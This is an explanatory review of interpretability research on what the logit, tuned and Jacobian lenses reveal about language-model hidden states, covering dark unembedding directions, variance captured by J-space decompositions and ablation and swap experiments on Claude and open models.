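The exact cutoff matters little here. On NQ-Swap, shuffling only the weakest 32 directions lowered Qwen's score from 0.88 to 0.76. With 64 directions it was 0.63, and with 128 it was 0.37. The researchers also changed the balance between the two parts:

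h′ = (1 + α) h_dark + (1 − α) h_visible, rescaled to the length of h

Enlarging the dark part made both models rely more on the passage, and shrinking it made them rely less. In Llama, the gain peaked around α = 0.2 and then declined, perhaps because larger edits produce states unlike any the model normally has.

The effect is much weaker in Llama, partly because of the choice of layers. At layers 16 to 19, Llama's score on NQ-Swap fell to 0.54, while the control left it at 0.88. But Qwen fell to 0.30 at the same layers, so a gap remains. Llama may carry more of this information in directions above the cutoff. Or its dark part may be shorter, as it is in the last layer, so that shuffling the same number of directions disturbs less of the state. The experiments matched each edit to its control within a model, but they didn't match the size of the edits between models. With only two models,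 we also can't tell which is typical. Kuleshova and colleagues suspect that the dark directions help steer attention heads, but they have not traced the mechanism.

### What a detector can read there

If the dark part reflects use of the context, its size might reveal when a model is making things up. Kuleshova and colleagues tested the Dark Matter Ratio as a detector of statements that the source text doesn't support. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random unsupported example above a random supported one. Guessing scores 0.5. On long answers to questions, the ratio alone scored 0.72 to 0.77 in three models. This signal is modest but specific to the dark directions. For Llama 2 7B, the ratio scored 0.72 in the dark space, 0.50 in an equally large space from the middle of the ranking and 0.52 in a random one.

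Hu and colleagues extracted more information from nearly the same directions by training a small network on them to detect false answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on questions from the NQ Open dataset, their detector's AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.60 when they chose directions from the decomposition at random. They call the dark space the "reasoning subspace" and the rest the "semantic subspace". The detector's success shows that the dark space contains information about whether an answer is correct, but not that the model reasons there.

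The labels also fit only if the dark part has almost no influence on the output. Hu and colleagues removed this part from the last hidden state and report that the model's chosen tokens kept their top ranks. Xu repeated the removal with Llama-3.1-8B on web text, and the original top token stayed first in 47% of texts, compared with 68% after random removals of the same length. The two tests used different prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement, but on ordinary text the dark part clearly affects which word comes next.

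A direction with a small singular value can still affect the choice between two tokens. Singular values count every token equally, so a direction that separates only "cup" from "glass" will have a small one. In the two instruction-tuned models that Xu tested on web text, the weakest 5% of directions accounted for 18% to 28% of the squared difference between the unembedding rows of the two leading candidates. Replacing the part of the hidden state in weak directions with its average had very uneven effects across texts. In the median text, it did about as much harm as a random edit of the same length, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss.

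### Dark directions inside a dictionary

The dark part can also change the output through normalization, without favouring any token. Suppose the visible part of the last hidden state has length 3 and the dark part has length 0. If a layer adds a dark vector of length 4, the state's total length grows from 3 to 5. Normalization divides by the total length, so the visible part reaches the unembedding at three fifths of its former size. If the dark vector adds nothing to the scores itself, every score shrinks by the same factor, so the tokens keep their ranking but the model becomes less confident. For two tokens whose scores were 2 apart, the gap falls to 1.2, and the probability of the higher-scoring one, considering only those two, drops from 88% to 77%.

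*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in GPT-2 Small and Llama 2 7B that work this way. They write mostly into the unembedding's weakest directions, and much of their effect passes through the normalization. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tests the role of normalization by ablating three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium. The ablation reduced the entropy of the model's predictions (how spread out the probabilities are) by over 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%. In a version of the model fine-tuned to run without normalization, the same ablation changed neither entropy nor loss.

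A logit lens would show little of what lies in these directions, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn it. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined an SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they measured what share of the norm of its encoder vector, which determines when the feature activates, lies in the ten weakest directions of the unembedding. A random vector in a model of this width would have a share of about 7%. The share was below 20% for 99.6% of the features. Most of the rest were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these made up 40% of the features active that often.

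Sun and colleagues then removed these directions one at a time. Some removals changed the output's entropy far more than removing random features did. For the pair of features with the largest effect, holding the normalization factor fixed eliminated most of the change, as expected if the features work by changing the length of the state. Other features in the group had almost no effect on entropy, and the researchers suggest that these may track something else, such as the attention sink.

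So a dictionary can include a direction that the output vocabulary barely registers, but that doesn't make the direction easy to interpret. The passages that activate these features have no obvious theme, and the tokens the features promote are mostly junk that the model rarely saw in training. The researchers learned what the entropy features do by intervening on them.

### Indirect effects

The unembedding is only the last part of the model to read the residual stream. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, separate a direction's direct effect on the scores from the effect it has through later layers. If v is the direction of a feature at layer l, a small increase in the feature's strength changes the scores at a rate of

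W (I + J_L) … (I + J_{l+1}) v

Here I leaves a vector as it is, and J_k is layer k's Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of the layer's update changes when each entry of its input changes slightly. (Lee and colleagues give attention and feed-forward networks separate Jacobians.) With one later layer, the expression becomes

W(I + J)v = Wv + WJv

The first term is the direct effect, and the logit lens includes only this term. For a dark direction, the direct effect is small by definition, but the second term, the indirect effect, can be any size. In the earlier example with "tea" and "coffee", the third entry of the hidden state has a direct effect of zero on both scores but an indirect effect of 1 on "coffee".

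To test whether the second term improves the readings, Lee and colleagues forced SAE features on at the end of neutral phrases such as "Findings show that" and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in rank. In GPT-2 Small, the logit lens's list of 25 tokens contained 12.6% of them, and the Query Lens list contained 15.2%. The figures for the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 were 6.1% and 10.6%. In two larger models, the gain was just over one percentage point. Including indirect effects helps, especially for features further from the output, but the linear approximation still misses most of what happens when a feature is forced on.

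Lee and colleagues chose their features at random, so these results don't show how large the indirect effects of dark directions are. The best evidence for those effects is still the first token's sink and the damage to copying in Qwen. Lee and colleagues also propose a general reason to expect them, the Subspace Channel Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each layer reads the stream through its own small set of directions, so layer 25 could depend on a direction that is dark to the unembedding.

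They tested the hypothesis in GPT-2 Small by fitting a linear map from features in an earlier layer to responses in a later one, for each of the 66 such pairs of layers. They limited each map to 64 of the model's 768 dimensions. Maps into the same later layer overlapped strongly, whichever layer the features came from, and maps into different layers overlapped much less. However, they measured the overlap between the maps' column spaces, which contain the responses, while what a layer reads depends on the row spaces. The result is therefore better evidence that each layer writes its responses into its own subspace than that it reads from one.

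## How much of a hidden state do the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses capture?

A lens scores every token in the vocabulary, and the full list of scores can preserve nearly everything in a hidden state. But a person reads only the top of the list, or an approximation of the state built from a few token vectors. In Anthropic's Claude models, such an approximation explains at most 10% of the variance beyond what random vectors would explain.

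### Three maps to the final layer

All three lenses score a hidden state h in the same way:

scores = W norm(Ah + b)

W is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the model's final normalization. The matrix A and the vector b stand in for the layers between h and the output, and the lenses differ only in how researchers choose A and b.

| Lens | A | b | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | I, which leaves h unchanged | 0 | No fitting |
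| Tuned lens | A trained matrix | A trained vector | Training to match the model's final prediction |
| J-lens | J, an average Jacobian | 0 | The model's own derivatives |

The matrix for the J-lens is

J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t]

The expression in brackets is the Jacobian that links the hidden state at position t to the final state at position t′ in one text. E averages these Jacobians over many texts, all positions t and all t′ ≥ t. Averaging keeps what a direction generally makes the model more likely to say and cancels much of what is specific to one text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, although ten were enough for the J-lens to outperform the other two lenses.

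The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so if A is invertible, the complete list of scores usually determines the hidden state except for its length, which normalization removes. In practice, some directions barely affect the scores, such as the dark directions in the logit lens. In the first third of Claude's layers, the J-lens vectors lie mostly in a small subspace, so the rest of the state barely affects the J-lens scores. Otherwise, most of the information is lost by shortening the list.

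### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

One prompt required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars before answering "red". Across successive layers, the top J-lens token changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but in the first 58% of the layers it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onward.

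The tuned lens does this because it is trained to use any clue to the final prediction, whether or not the model has reached that prediction yet. If an early state already shows that a colour word is coming, the lens may guess the most likely colour, which displaces "Mars". The J-lens depends on how changes in the state affect the output, so it has no such training target.

The researchers compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found the most concepts in all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was small in two. The tuned lens found the fewest, and almost none in the two sets where the researchers applied the lenses at a full stop or a line break, because the next token reveals little there. However, the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's own next token, and the J-lens was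 worst. Predicting the output well is therefore not evidence that a lens captures the steps leading to it.

The tuned lens also captures less of the hidden state in early layers than its predictions suggest. In the first third of the model, its matrix A is almost the identity, and nearly all its improvement over the logit lens comes from the bias b. Since b is the same for every state, that improvement doesn't depend on the text.

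### Rebuilding a state from a few tokens

The rows of WJ are the J-lens vectors, one for each token. Before normalization, a token's score is the inner product of its vector with h. To find out how much of the state these vectors account for, researchers approximate it as

h ≈ c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + … + c_n v_n

where v_i is the vector for token i, no weight c_i is negative, and at most k weights are above zero. The J-space, which contains all such sums, is not a subspace, because adding two states that each need 25 tokens can give a state that needs 50.

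Trying every combination is impossible. A vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, like that of the open model Qwen3.6-27B, has more than 10^109 sets of 25. Researchers use gradient pursuit instead, which builds up one set step by step:

1. Start with no tokens, so that the remainder is h itself.
2. Take the inner product of the remainder with every token's vector, and add the token with the largest.
3. Adjust the weights of all the chosen tokens in the direction that shrinks the remainder fastest, without letting any become negative.
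4. Recalculate the remainder and return to step 2 until there are k tokens.

In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) ran this on Qwen's full vocabulary in 24 seconds, but notes that it may not find the best possible set.

There is a remainder only because k is limited. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). A positive sum of at most two of them can produce any point in the plane. The state (3, 1), for example, is three times the first plus the second. If we allow only one token, the best approximation is (3, 0), which leaves (0, 1), or 10% of the squared length. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the J-lens vectors in real models also typically span the whole stream. Lifting the restrictions would therefore remove the remainder, but the result would no longer be a short,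 readable list of words.

### Twenty-five tokens and a tenth of the variance

The Anthropic researchers set the limit by adding J-lens vectors until the next one improved the approximation by less than a vector from a random control set of the same size. They reached this point at a median of around 25 vectors in layers between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model, and almost immediately in the first third of the layers.

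The top 25 J-lens tokens represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, about six of the words it had read so far were among the top 25 tokens in at least one layer, but only one or two were at any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared once Claude had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. Many tokens together seem to represent the category.

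The researchers then set k to the median for each layer and measured the variance explained at five layers. It was never more than 10 percentage points above the variance explained by the random control. The control itself can explain a substantial share. By a rough calculation for a model with 5,120 dimensions, like Qwen3.6-27B, the best 25 of 248,320 random vectors would explain about 7% of the squared length of a state with no preferred direction. If the 25 vectors were fixed in advance, they would explain about 0.5%.

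The J-space also captures little of the variance in vectors for individual concepts. The researchers recorded the hidden state just before Claude answered "Tell me about" a concept, then subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. A J-space component built from 16 tokens explained a median of 6% to 7% of the resulting vector's variance. This figure includes variance explained by chance, which the 10% ceiling excludes. The best 16 random vectors would already explain about 5% in a model of Qwen's width, and less in a wider model. For vectors that represent an unspoken intermediate step, such as a country the model must identify before answering, 25 tokens explained roughly 10% to 15%.

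Massive activations could lower every share measured against the hidden state's total variance. If Claude has a dominant direction like those Delisle and Tan found in open models, and the measurement includes it, a lens that misses this direction could explain only a small share of the variance even if it captured most of the rest.

### The first third of the layers

The Jacobian lens shows almost nothing intelligible in the first third of the model. Either those layers contain little that the model could put into words, or the lens fails there.

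The Anthropic researchers tested this without the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then switched sharply to the other. The J-lens readings become intelligible at the same depth, so the boundary reflects a real change in the model. But the early states still contained the mixture, and the experiment doesn't rule out that some of their content could be put into words.

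The lens may also fail in early layers, because J replaces all the later layers with a single linear map. This approximation can get worse as J replaces more layers.

### What falls outside

To see what the J-space leaves out, the researchers applied the J-lens to the direction of each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature and measured whether the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. Only a small fraction of features aligned with the J-space in this sense. The rest mostly involved syntax and low-level bookkeeping.

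Two examples show Claude using such information without any sign of it in the lens. When Claude continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the line at about the right place, but no numbers appeared among the top J-lens tokens anywhere in the prompt. When Claude was asked how long the line was in the same kind of text, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 positions. In the second example, Claude correctly continued a sentence with an adjective, although "adjective" never appeared in the lens. The word appeared when Claude was asked what part of speech would come next.

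The same fact can be inside the J-space for one task and outside it for another, so we can't draw up a fixed list of what the J-space excludes. Not everything outside it is low-level. The basic J-lens has vectors for "prompt" and "injection" but none for "prompt injection", and some abstract concepts may be spread across many tokens. The next feed-forward network also strongly amplified the SAE features most aligned with the J-space, in some layers even more than the J-lens vectors themselves. The researchers take this as evidence that J-lens vectors only approximate the directions the model uses.

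### Growth and consistency

Averaging Jacobians gives some directions much more weight than others. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show which ones. Let K be the Jacobian for one context and one distance between positions, G the average of K over distances within that context, and J the average of G over contexts. For a direction v of length 1,

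‖Jv‖ = growth × consistency across positions × consistency across contexts

growth = E‖Kv‖

consistency across positions = E‖Gv‖ / E‖Kv‖

consistency across contexts = ‖Jv‖ / E‖Gv‖

Growth is the average size of the response to a small push along v. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and fall when responses at different positions or in different contexts point in different directions and cancel. The product of the three factors is exactly ‖Jv‖, because all the other terms cancel.

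Suppose a push along one direction always changes the final state by (2, 0). Its growth is 2 and its consistency is perfect, so its weight in J is 2. A push along a second direction changes the final state by (5, 0) at odd distances and (−5, 0) at even ones. Its growth is 5, but the average change over an even number of distances is zero. A push along a third direction changes the final state by (5, 0) in half of all texts and (−5, 0) in the other half, so the average change over texts is also zero. The second and third directions change the final state 2.5 times as much as the first, but they have zero weight in J.

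This would explain why syntax tends to fall outside the J-space, since part of speech changes at almost every position while a document's topic persists. Inconsistency across contexts could have more serious effects. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a text that begins by declaring "opposite day", which changes how the model should process everything after it.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small two-layer transformers trained to predict the output of an artificial random process. The process had three independent parts, each moving around a ring of states. When the parts differed only in how long they persisted, the lens ranked them by persistence. In another test, the parts moved around an eight-state ring at 0, 2 or 4 steps per token. The lens ranked the stationary part first and the fastest last, with one exception in one layer. The theory fit less well for the third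 factor. When the meaning of one part flipped unpredictably, the trained transformers responded to that part much more consistently than the theory predicted. Ostrow and colleagues have not tested the predictions in a full-sized language model.

The J-lens vector for a token is a mixture of these favoured directions:

v_token = Jᵀw = σ_1 (u_1 · w) r_1 + σ_2 (u_2 · w) r_2 + …

Here w is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Each r_i is a direction in the hidden state, u_i is the direction of the response it produces in the final layer, and σ_i = ‖Jr_i‖ is its weight. So a direction contributes strongly to a token's vector if its weight is large and its response lines up with w.

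How much hidden states vary along a direction doesn't affect whether the lens favours it. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a favoured direction can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. For example, if a hidden state has two coordinates, x and y, and the later layers always multiply x by 0.1 and y by 3, the lens favours y. If x has a variance of 99 and y has a variance of 1, y explains 1% of the total variance. Swapping the variances raises this to 99% without changing J. The theory is therefore compatible with any figure, including the 10% ceiling in Claude.

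### A short horizon

The definition of J covers effects on all future positions, but Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, found that effects on nearby positions dominate. The lens may therefore show less about what the model might say much later than the definition suggests. They measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions in Qwen3-8B, and a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or a close neighbour, and most of the rest involved a few positions that influence, or respond to, many others.

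They then rebuilt the lens from selected pairs and tested it on the same six kinds of prompts that Anthropic used. The table gives two measures, each averaged over the six kinds. The first counts the combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens. The second counts the consecutive layers, going back from the last, at which the correct next token ranked first.

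| Position pairs used | Places showing the intermediate concept | Layers showing the next token |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 0.94 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 1.00 |
| Different positions only | 15.0 | 0.63 |

The lens retained 91% of its ability to show intermediate concepts when it used only each position's effect on its own output. The effects on later positions were also useful, but mostly redundant. Yan and colleagues report results from only one model and describe their work as unfinished.

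They also interpret J as a forecast. Let y be the average of the final states from position t onward. The best linear prediction of y from h has the slope

B = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

If h is Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) and y is a smooth function of h, the average Jacobian equals B. For example, let y = h³ for a single number h. If h follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. But if h is always 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, while the best-fitting line has slope 1.

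Ostrow and colleagues object that hidden states are far from Gaussian, partly because of massive activations. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the resulting error. They find that this error and the error from replacing a nonlinear function with a linear one are both largest in early layers, which supports the view that the lens itself works poorly there. J also differs from the best forecast because the final states depend on hidden states at other positions. A fitted forecast includes the effect of any correlation with those states, while the Jacobian holds them fixed. If J were the best forecast, the J-lens would be a kind of tuned lens with a longer-range target, and it would be harder to explain why only the tuned lens skips intermediate steps.

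Yan and colleagues report that the Jacobian shrinks with depth, but Mazaheri shows that its size depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, so comparisons between layers need care. In Qwen3.5-9B, Mazaheri doubled the scale of the residual stream from layer 20 onward and compensated elsewhere so that the outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. The average diagonal entry of the Jacobian at layer 19 doubled, but the lens readings did not change. Comparisons within one layer, such as between position pairs, don't have this problem.

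### A high rank is not membership

The top tokens in the J-lens are not always the ones that make up the J-space component. Mazaheri compared tokens' lens ranks with their weights in a 25-token decomposition at layer 39 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B, using passages in 20 languages and the token for each passage's language. The correlation between rank and weight was only 0.24. In one case the token ranked 13,332nd but had a positive weight, and in another it ranked third but had no weight.

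This can happen because token vectors overlap. Suppose h = (10, 1) and three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Their scores are 10, 8.6 and 1. Gradient pursuit picks the first token, which leaves a remainder of (0, 1). The second token's inner product with this remainder is 0.6 and the third's is 1, so it adds the third token rather than the second. The second had a high score only because it resembles the first. In Qwen, the vectors for the 20 languages had an average pairwise cosine of 0.50.

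A token can therefore be prominent in the lens and absent from the J-space decomposition, or the reverse. The weights are also unstable: changing the limit k changed the language's weight by up to a factor of 9.1.

A hidden state can contain information even when the matching token has no weight in its decomposition. Mazaheri asked a model whether a passage contained a question mark, which it can answer without identifying the passage's language. The language's token had a positive weight in only 1 of 200 cases, but a linear probe on the hidden state at the same place in the prompt identified the language 57.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four candidates listed in the prompt. Other tokens in the decomposition might still carry some of the information, so the result doesn't show that all of it lies outside the J-space.

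### What survives in the scores

A probe can also measure how much information a lens preserves. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed three vision-language models images of simple coloured objects and had them answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a particular object was present. They then trained linear probes to recover other facts about the image from the full hidden state, from tuned lens scores at every layer, or from the model's final scores. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

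| What the probe receives | Object's colour | Object's size | Object's position | Average error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 11% | 2.00 |
| Full hidden state, best layer | 85% | 89% | 37% | 0.60 |
| Tuned lens, all spellings of "yes" and "no" | 84% | 87% | 33% | 0.74 |
| Tuned lens, "Yes" and "No" | 62% | 81% | 21% | 1.13 |
| Final scores, "Yes" and "No" | 14% | 56% | 11% | 1.78 |
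| Final scores, about 70 top tokens | 85% | 81% | 25% | 1.27 |

The tuned lens scores for about a dozen tokens preserve nearly all the information the probe could recover about the queried object, and somewhat less about the rest of the image. The comparison slightly favors the lens, because its scores come from all layers, while the hidden state comes from only one. The study did not test the J-lens. It also used questions about images, so the figures may not apply to plans or beliefs in text.

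Even so, the contrast with the variance figures is large. Two scores per layer are a tiny part of a state with thousands of dimensions, but they were enough to identify the object's colour 62% of the time, compared with 12% by guessing. A person reading the lens output would not have learned the colour, because it is encoded only in the exact scores for "Yes" and "No".

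## Does the model compute with what the lenses leave out?

The model does compute with what the lenses leave out, but how much depends on the task. When Claude has to name a concept or chain facts, most of the measurable effect comes from the small part of the hidden state that the J-lens captures. But Claude still breaks lines at the right width and continues a passage in the right language after experimenters overwrite the matching J-lens content, so it must get that information from somewhere else.

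### Naming a concept

For a fair comparison, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses concept vectors that come from "Tell me about" prompts rather than from the lens. It splits each vector into its J-space part, which holds only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. Claude is then asked to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports or countries, and name it. During the run, the chosen item is swapped for another using one part of the concept vectors at a time. A swap succeeds if the new item reaches the model's top five answers.

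| What the researchers swapped | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two words | 88% |
| The J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vectors | 5% |
| The rest, with the relevant J-lens coordinates clamped | 0% |

The researchers scaled all the edits to the same size, but in an unedited concept vector, the J-space part is only about a quarter as long as the rest. The comparison therefore shows which part has more effect per unit of length, not how much each part contributes in a normal run.

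A second experiment suggests that the scaling doesn't explain the gap. The researchers told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed, while adding a concept to the hidden states of the user's message. Claude reported the concept nearly as often when they added only the J-space part of the concept vector as when they added the pure J-lens vector. It rarely reported the concept when they added the rest of the concept vector, even at several times the strength.

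### What the clamp tests

Clamping the J-lens coordinates at their undisturbed values shows whether later layers read a concept directly from outside the J-space or first convert it into those coordinates.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of a country it has inferred. Layer 20 represents "China" in a direction outside the J-space, layer 25 copies it into the J-lens coordinate for "China", and layer 30 uses that coordinate to produce "Beijing". If we replace China with France at layer 20, the answer changes to "Paris". If we also clamp the J-lens coordinates to their original values, layer 25 can't pass the change on, so the answer stays "Beijing". But if layer 30 reads the direction outside the J-space directly, the answer changes to "Paris" despite the clamp.

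In the naming task, the clamp removed the remaining 5%, but this is weak evidence about where the concept was. Near the end of the model, the J-lens vector for "Rugby" is almost the same as the row of the unembedding matrix that gives "Rugby" its score, so holding the state fixed along that vector at every layer would block almost any route to saying the word.

### Unspoken steps

The clamp is more informative when the concept is an intermediate step than when it is the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude first has to identify a spider. Swapping the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the top answer from "8" to "6". Across 50 such two-hop prompts, these swaps put the new answer first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

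Swaps of the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the stack of layers than swaps of the answer, such as "8". If swapping the animals worked only because the vector for "spider" contains a little of "8", both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers then built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged hidden states over prompts that imply the concept through different clues, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates. The J-space part of these vectors holds 10% to 15% of their variance. On 90 two-hop prompts, swapping that part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, about as often as swapping the raw J-lens vectors (60%). Swapping the rest succeeded 28% of the time, but only 6% when the intermediate's J-lens coordinates were held fixed.

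The part that the lens leaves out affected the reasoning in about 25 of the 90 prompts. In about 20 of those, the effect depended on J-lens coordinates, probably because later layers had converted the edit into them. A J-lens reading at one layer could miss such a concept when a reading a few layers later would show it. The clamp may also have blocked more than the researchers intended, because it covered all the tokens in the concept's J-space part. For a concept like China, those could include words close to the answer.

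On two-hop prompts, the logit and tuned lenses leave out more of what the model uses than the J-lens does. Ablating the J-lens vector for an intermediate answer changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as ablating the logit-lens or tuned-lens vector for the same word.

### Tasks that survive the swap

In another set of experiments, the researchers gave Claude different tasks that depend on the same fact. For example, they showed it a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French". In a passage with lines of fixed width, they replaced the J-lens vector for each number in the forties with the vector for the matching number in the sixties.

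| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Yes | Yes |
| Give the line's length in characters | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
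| Continue the text with line breaks | About the right width | The same width |

The pattern held across eight passages for language and eleven for line width. The researchers describe it as a difference between flexible and automatic computation. A flexible task requires the model to supply a piece of information to whatever operation the prompt asks for, such as recalling an author or a currency, while in an automatic task a learned routine uses the information in one fixed way.

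*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) suggests why a model might work like this. If many parts of a network produce and use the concept "basketball", it is efficient for them all to use the same direction for it, much as programmers agree on a shared interface. If only one part reads what another part writes, the two can use a private direction. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the review at Anthropic's request. Anthropic published it with commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

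The two surviving language tasks are weaker evidence than the line breaks. The researchers swapped the language only at the question's tokens, so the model could still use the unchanged hidden states of the passage. They also swapped only the languages' names, and other J-lens tokens, such as Spanish words, might indicate the language too. In the line-width experiment, they applied the swap at every position, and no numbers appeared in the J-lens while Claude continued the text. The width could still be in the J-space under a word that isn't a number, but Claude more likely keeps its count outside the J-space.

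The distinction also has limited predictive value so far. The researchers suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a working definition of "automatic", which would make it trivially true that automatic tasks don't need the J-space. They acknowledge that they can't predict whether an arbitrary new task will need it.

### Fourteen tasks without the strongest J-lens content

To test the distinction more broadly, the researchers removed J-space content without choosing particular concepts. At each token position, they set the hidden state's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors to zero. They spared the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens in an undisturbed run, so that the ablation would affect the model's reasoning rather than its ability to say the answer. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

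| Effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging grammaticality (CoLA) |
| Falls well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarizing, trivia questions (TriviaQA), two-hop questions, translating, writing sonnets |
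| Much smaller loss with written reasoning | Mathematical word problems (GSM8K), which the researchers tested both with and without it |

Written reasoning probably helps because it lets the model record intermediate results. Suppose a problem requires adding 4 and 17, doubling the sum and adding 7. A model that answers directly has to hold 21 and then 42 in its hidden states, where the ablation can remove them. A model that writes "4 + 17 = 21" can then read 21 from its input, so each remaining step needs less reasoning in the hidden states.

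The other results fit the flexible–automatic distinction, but they also fit a simpler one. In all five tasks that survived, the model chooses from a few labels or from material already in the prompt, while in the seven that collapsed, it has to produce words that aren't in the prompt. The rule for sparing tokens may contribute to this difference, because a label such as "positive" or "B" would usually be among the ten most likely next tokens.

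Performance on TriviaQA collapsed, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions held up. The TriviaQA result seems to conflict with Anthropic's plain-language summary of the research, which lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. TriviaQA questions may require more than one step of recall, or the J-space may matter more for retrieving a fact than for recognizing it among four options.

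At most positions in ordinary text, the ablation changed the next-token prediction much less than it did on two-hop questions. Where the prediction changed, the original one had often depended on something the model had inferred about the passage, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In these cases, the ablated model was still fluent, but its prediction was more generic.

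The researchers also disrupted the J-space indirectly, by disabling the 1% of attention heads that seem most specialized in carrying J-lens content between positions. In the most affected layers, only 67% of the top 25 J-lens tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% after they disabled random heads. Despite this large change in the lens readout, most ordinary predictions stayed the same. The model's top next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But in the implanted-thought experiment, Claude reported the concept only 9% of the time, down from 54%.

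### Objections

The choice of tasks favours the J-lens, which selects directions by their average effect on the words a model says. Its vectors should therefore do well when the test is whether the model says a word, and the researchers accept this for the naming task. The two-hop experiments are less circular because the intermediate concept never appears in the output, but they and most of the other tests still measure success by the next word. None of the tests compares the two parts in a computation whose result the model doesn't express for hundreds of tokens.

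Another objection is that the J-space contains only concepts with a one-token name. Many models split numbers into digits, for example, but Nanda still expects them to have a direction for twenty-two. A swap of such a concept would fall outside the J-space even if the model used the concept as flexibly as any other. The 28% for the remainder in two-hop reasoning may therefore include flexible computation with concepts that have no one-token name.

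The lens vectors are also noisy estimates of the directions the model uses. Nanda argues that this noise matters more for interventions than for reading. If a J-lens vector has a cosine of 0.7 with the real direction for a concept, the correct word can still rank first in the lens. But ablating that vector leaves 51% of the concept's squared length, because 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The model might therefore still perform the task using what is left. Subtracting a larger multiple of the vector would remove more of the concept but would also add more of the vector's error to the state.

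This makes the many failed swaps hard to interpret. To see whether different computations use the same J-lens vector, the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in 16 kinds of prompt. After they replaced France with China, for instance, the model should give China's capital, language and continent. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

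Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or its direction for "three" may not line up with the J-lens vector for that token. The results fit both explanations. If the model stores numbers in another shared format, the lens misses part of its working memory as well as automatic processing.

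### An independent replication

Nanda is convinced of the main claim that models have a shared space for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. A calculation and a rhyme by Claude Opus 4.5 were among the results Nanda found most persuasive. On "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top at successively later layers, and the researchers confirmed the order with vectors made by averaging hidden states instead of using the lens. In the rhyme, Claude planned to end a line with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". When the planned word was swapped for "light", it wrote "the morning light", which showed that the planned word had influenced the word before it.

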